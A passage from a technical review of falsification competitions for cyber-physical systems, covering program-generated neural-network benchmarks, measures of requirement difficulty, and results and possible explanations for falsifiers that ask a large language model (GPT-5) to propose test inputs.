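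The organisers promote the suite as a baseline for research, and they also want independent checking to become as common in published experiments as the benchmarks themselves. The models and results are public, so the developer of a new falsifier can run the same tasks and compare the numbers. The new methods for neural controllers described earlier mostly lack a shared baseline. The random-sampling results are especially useful because anyone can see whether a tool improves on them.

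### More test systems or stricter rules

New test systems could include harder requirements and more neural controllers. They would also reduce the effect of tuning, because teams have worked with most of the current models for years. A model that teams first see during the competition would show how well a tool works without a hand-written score or settings found by trial and error. Systems built to contain a known violation would make failed searches easier to interpret.

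The problems with the averages, the copied results and the unequal budgets require stricter rules, and adding models would not fix them. The organisers could report the number of simulations used per success, ask for more than ten runs on requirements where the tools differ, and give every tool the same budget for each requirement. They would also have to enforce the limit of 1,500 simulations per run. In 2025, FReaK's seven successful runs on CCx in instance 2 averaged 1,723.6 simulations, so at least one exceeded the limit.

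SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers, has gone further. It stopped counting unconfirmed results where it had a way to check them (*Software Verification 10th Comparative Evaluation SV COMP 2021*, 2021). It also aims to provide computing resources to developers without access to a cluster (*Progress on Software Verification SV COMP 2022*, 2022). ARCH-COMP has taken a step in this direction with a separate repeatability evaluation, which received software for 25 tools from seven categories in 2022 (Johnson, *ARCH-COMP22 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, 2022). Running all falsifiers on one machine with one version of MATLAB would be the natural next step.

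Stricter rules, however, would exclude tools from an already small competition. The falsification competition had eight tools in 2026, while SV-COMP had 47 participating systems in 2022. Requiring every tool to attempt every requirement in both variants would have excluded at least four of the eight (CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal and GLLMPro). The organisers accept partial entries to avoid such exclusions. They could keep doing so and also publish a separate ranking for the tasks that all the ranked tools attempted under the same conditions.

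## Generated test systems and language-model falsifiers, 2025 to 2026

Until 2025, every model in the falsification competition was hand-built. That year the organisers added five program-generated models because researchers had too few benchmarks. In 2026, two research groups published results for falsifiers that use a large language model (LLM) to suggest inputs. LLMs may have learned about the older benchmarks from published papers, but a freshly generated benchmark is new to every tool.

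### From a formula to a test system

The program is called FalBenchGen. Deyun Lyu, who helped create the 2022 benchmark of paired controllers, proposed the five models for the competition. As Khandait and colleagues described it in 2025, the process has four steps.

1. Choose an STL formula.
2. Produce pairs of input and output signals that satisfy the formula.
3. Train a neural network to compute the output signal from the input signal. The five models use recurrent networks and long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, which help a network retain information over many time steps.
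4. Use the trained network as the test system and give it a requirement to falsify.

The formula in the first step can control how common violations are. In an invented example, the input consists of four constant segments with values between 0 and 1. The formula states that the output b rises above 20 if the first and third segments are both above 0.9, and otherwise stays below 15. A network that learns this perfectly violates the requirement b < 20 on 1% of random inputs (0.1 × 0.1). Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 lowers the share to 0.09%.

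However, a trained network only approximates its training signals. If a signal peaks at 20.3 and the network's output is 0.5 too low, the output peaks at 19.8 and the intended violation does not occur. The designer therefore has to simulate the trained network on at least one input meant to cause a violation and confirm that it does. Khandait and colleagues list the requirement for each of the five models, but they do not explain how it relates to the formula used in training or give a violating input.

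Generated benchmarks already existed for tools that prove systems safe. Wetzlinger and Althoff proposed a generator in *Randomized Generation of Arbitrarily Difficult Verification Benchmarks for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2024) because existing evaluations depended on a limited selection of benchmarks. Their method covers only linear systems.

### Results for the five models

The models are called SB1 to SB5, for "synthetic benchmark". Each has one or two inputs between 0 and 1 and runs for 24 seconds. An input may jump at most once every six seconds, so a falsifier that divides each input into equal segments has to choose only four numbers per input.

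The table shows the best result for each model within the limit of 1,500 simulations per run. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in parentheses, the mean number of simulations in those runs.

| Model | Requirement | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB1 | always[0,24] (b < 20) | 4 (864.8) | 3 (860.3) |
| SB2 | always[0,18] (b > 90 or eventually[0,6] (b < 50)) | 0 | 0 |
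| SB3 | eventually[6,12] (b > 10) → always[18,24] (b > −10) | 10 (212.9) | 10 (1,325) |
| SB4 | always[0,19] (always[0,5] (b1 ≤ 20) or eventually[0,5] (b2 ≥ 40)) | 6 (101.2) | 10 (21) |
| SB5 | always[0,17] eventually[0,2] (always[0,1] (b1 ≥ 9) → always[1,5] (b2 ≥ 9)) | 10 (210.3) | 10 (9) |

The last two requirements closely follow two requirements for the line of cars, with the same constants but shorter time windows. In 2025, FlexiFal's successful runs averaged 7,000 simulations on SB1, 4,250 on SB4 and 4,000 on SB5, all far above the limit. Those results no longer appear in 2026.

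The five models differ widely in difficulty. CRLFal falsified SB5 after nine simulations on average, but no tool has falsified SB2 in either year. The ATheNA team wrote a score for SB2 that favours inputs starting near 0.35 and dropping to 0 after six seconds, but still did not falsify it. The 2025 organisers called SB2 an interesting challenge, but no violating input is known, so the system may always meet its requirement. The organisers could settle this by asking the designer for a violating input and keeping it secret from the teams.

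Most of the suite has two safeguards, random-sampling results and independent checking. Neither year's report gives random-sampling results for these models, and it is unclear whether the checking program supports them. In 2025 Khandait and colleagues wrote that they had extended the program to all five models, but the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues lists the five as unsupported. The 2026 tables nevertheless mark some results for these models as confirmed.

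### No plant and no controller

A generated model is a single neural network that turns an input signal into an output signal. It has no plant, no separate controller and no feedback between the two. Including the five generated models would raise the share of the suite's models that contain a neural network from two of seven to seven of 12, but there would still be two neural controllers.

A black-box falsifier uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so generated models can show how well its search handles rare violations or complicated formulas. The organisers could also generate unfamiliar models every year. But the results carry over to real systems only if the robustness landscapes are similar, and nobody has shown that a recurrent network trained on artificial signals has a landscape like that of a car with a neural controller.

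A variation on the method could help fill the gap. Researchers could keep an existing plant, such as the cruise control, and train a network to imitate its traditional controller except in one rare situation, where the training data contain a dangerous command. This would produce a neural controller in a real feedback loop, with a fault in a known place. The planted fault might still differ from faults that arise by accident in DRL training.

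### A number for difficulty

Users of a model, whether generated or hand-built, need to know how hard it is to falsify. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025), the paper on FlexiFal, lists a "degree of difficulty" for each requirement, defined as the share of random runs that violate it. A higher number means an easier task, so the name is slightly misleading. The table gives this share for three of the paper's requirements, and the last two columns are derived from it.

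| Requirement | Share of random runs with a violation | Average random simulations per violation | Chance of success in 1,500 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (NAV3) | 2.77% | 36 | Nearly 100% |
| Two tanks (TT1) | 0.32% | About 310 | 99% |
| Navigation (NAV1) | 0.003% | About 33,000 | 4% |

Success in all ten runs is unremarkable on the first two requirements but impressive on the third. If a suite published this number for every requirement, readers could tell which successes are impressive without running anything themselves.

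The measure has to specify the shape of the inputs, because random inputs violate the first-gear requirement far more often with the prescribed shape than with free shapes. Very small shares also take many simulations to estimate. A researcher would need about 330,000 random simulations to observe ten violations of NAV1.

A task with a low share can still be easy for other kinds of search. Random sampling never broke the transmission's speed limit, and the share for that task is probably below 0.02%, but anyone who has driven a car could guess an input that breaks it. A suite could therefore list a second number, such as the success rate of a standard guided search.

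### Asking a language model for inputs

Ali Kaya and Ivan Porres entered GLLMPro in the 2026 competition with OpenAI's GPT-5 as its LLM. The tool prompts the LLM with the requirement, the permitted inputs and the robustness of earlier tests, and requests up to eight new inputs at a time. A filter discards suggestions that are malformed, outside the permitted range or identical to an earlier test. GLLMPro then simulates the rest and adds their robustness to the next prompt. Only simulated inputs count towards the limit of 1,500.

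For each suggestion, the LLM also lists the earlier tests it builds on and gives a short reason. After a run, Kaya and Porres can use this to check whether the search mostly refined promising inputs or tried new regions.

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026, prompts an LLM for one input at a time. Each prompt includes the ten most recent tests, with the output signals at several moments and the critical time, which is the moment that determines the robustness value. For the near miss on the speed limit, the prompt attributes the robustness of 0.419 to a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

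Nested formulas make the critical time harder to find. Take always[0,10] eventually[1,3] (x ≥ 0), and suppose the "always" requirement is closest to failing at second 2. The inner "eventually" then covers seconds 3 to 5. If x is highest in that window at second 3, the critical time is second 3, because lowering x then would bring the run closer to a violation.

### Results

The next table compares GLLMPro with random sampling on selected requirements from the 2026 competition, with prescribed input shapes. Each cell again gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations. A dash means no result.

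| Requirement | Random sampling | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: car speed (AT1) | 0 | 10 (1) |
| Transmission: engine speed (AT2) | 10 (18.8) | 10 (1) |
| Pacemaker | 6 (575.8) | 10 (4.8) |
| Magnet | 10 (277.2) | 10 (158.2) |
| Magnet, wider tolerance | – | 10 (170.1) |
| Transmission: staying in first gear (AT51) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (36.4) |
| Transmission: staying in fourth gear (AT54) | 10 (47.9) | 10 (161) |
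| Line of cars: nested condition (CC5) | 10 (37.4) | 7 (250.9) |

GLLMPro found a violation of the speed limit on the first simulation in all ten runs. It did worse than random sampling on the last three requirements. It has no results for the condenser, the generated models or the two line-of-cars requirements that best separated the other tools.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 requirements with free input shapes, using the smaller GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations per run. They compared it with the best tool from the 2025 competition on each requirement, ranking tools by successful runs and then by mean simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties. On six, it succeeded on the first simulation in every run. It falsified the requirement on all gaps in the line of cars after an average of nine simulations, compared with 110.5 for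 FReaK, the best earlier tool.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues wrongly list random sampling as failing in all ten runs on the F-16, the condenser and two of the magnet's requirements. According to the 2025 competition report, nobody had run it on those four in this variant.

### Reasoning, recall or extreme values

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues argue that LLMs use the meaning of signal names such as "throttle" and "speed". They inspected the reasoning of a third model, the open-source gpt-oss-20b, on the task of breaking the speed limit. Its reasoning included the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed", and it proposed full throttle with no braking. They acknowledge that this does not show how the models behind their main results produced their inputs.

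The LLM may instead have learned the answer from published papers. Researchers have written about the transmission model for over a decade, and the competition reports contain hints. The 2025 report, for example, says that ATheNA's hand-written score for the speed limit favours high throttle and low braking. It is unknown whether these LLMs' training data included such reports. General knowledge of cars leads to the same input, so recall is not needed to explain the result.

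A simpler explanation is that LLMs tend to suggest extreme or round values. Breaking the speed limit takes nearly full throttle, an extreme value. A search limited to constant inputs at the ends of their ranges would have four combinations of throttle and brake to test and would succeed after 2.5 simulations on average. ForeSee, which uses no language model, also falsified two of the fuel controller's requirements on its first simulation in every run.

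Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on all three explanations. They first ran the small GPT-5 nano with a bare prompt that numbered the inputs and gave their ranges but left out the signal names and the requirement. They then added both.

| Requirement | Bare prompt | With names and requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission: car speed (AT1) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) |
| Transmission: car speed at low engine speed, 20 s (AT6c) | 7 (61.1) | 10 (13.3) |
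| Line of cars: nested condition (CC5) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) |
| Magnet, several parts | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |

The added text clearly helped on the transmission. But even with the bare prompt, the model found inputs that broke the speed limit in nine of ten runs, using at most 100 simulations per run, while random sampling found none with 1,500. So part of the model's advantage over random sampling comes from how it chooses numbers and does not depend on names. On CC5, the added text made the search worse, perhaps because the model misinterpreted the nested formula.

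The magnet result is odd because the LLM, with no information about the system, found an input that violated the requirement on its first attempt in every run, while four competing entries never found one with free input shapes. One of them, ConBO-LS, builds its signals the same way as LLM-Falsifier. An LLM might hold the reference position exactly constant, which a numerical search would rarely do. The permitted range may also have differed between the experiments.

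The experiment added the names and the requirement together, so it cannot separate reasoning from recall. Neither group reports a test with renamed signals, and the GLLMPro team says it kept the original names. The table lists the results expected under each explanation for three possible tests.

| Test | Reasoning from names | Recall of published benchmarks | Preference for extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
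| Published system, neutral names | Worse | Possibly unchanged, because the formula's constants may identify the benchmark | Unchanged |
| New system, meaningful names | Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged if extreme inputs cause the violation |
| Published system, throttle and brake labels swapped | Much worse at first | Worse if the model recalls a recipe by name | Unchanged |

Generated models would be well suited to testing language-model falsifiers, because FalBenchGen can produce a system after an LLM's training has ended, and the LLM can't infer the physics from output names such as b1 and b2. The five existing models would be a start, though their requirements are already public.

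### Neural controllers and cost

The two LLM tools had very different results on the levitating magnet. LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten runs on the magnet's basic requirement. Random sampling needed an average of 38.6 simulations in the same variant of the competition, so it would succeed about 93% of the time with a limit of 100. GLLMPro succeeded in all ten runs with prescribed input shapes. On the wider tolerance, it was the best tool of 2026, since no other succeeded in more than five runs.

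The different limits explain part of this contrast. GLLMPro needed a median of 113 simulations on the basic requirement, so at least half of its runs would have failed under a limit of 100. It also used a larger model and had only three numbers to choose. Physical reasoning probably contributed little to its success on the magnet, because the name "reference position" does not indicate which three values will cause a violation. LLM-Falsifier never falsified the condenser.

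Comparing tools by the number of simulations they need favours those that spend a long time choosing each input. With GPT-5 mini, each step of LLM-Falsifier on the transmission took 81.8 seconds on average. For one requirement, the tool needed 3.3 steps, or about 270 seconds, while random sampling needed 74.4 simulations. The LLM would save time only if each simulation took longer than roughly four seconds. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recommend the method for systems that take a lot of computation to simulate. Their whole evaluation cost on the order of $100.

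### Python models

In 2025 the organisers announced that they would revise the rules to admit models written in Python. They had not done so by 2026, when they repeated the plan and said the change would also admit tools that cannot work with Simulink. This could make neural controllers easier to add, since researchers commonly train them in Python and would no longer have to rebuild the plant in Simulink. Teams could also avoid differences between MATLAB versions, although the organisers would still need to specify the versions of Python and its libraries.

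The rule change alone would not provide new test systems, and neither the falsification competition nor AINNCS added a neural controller in 2026.
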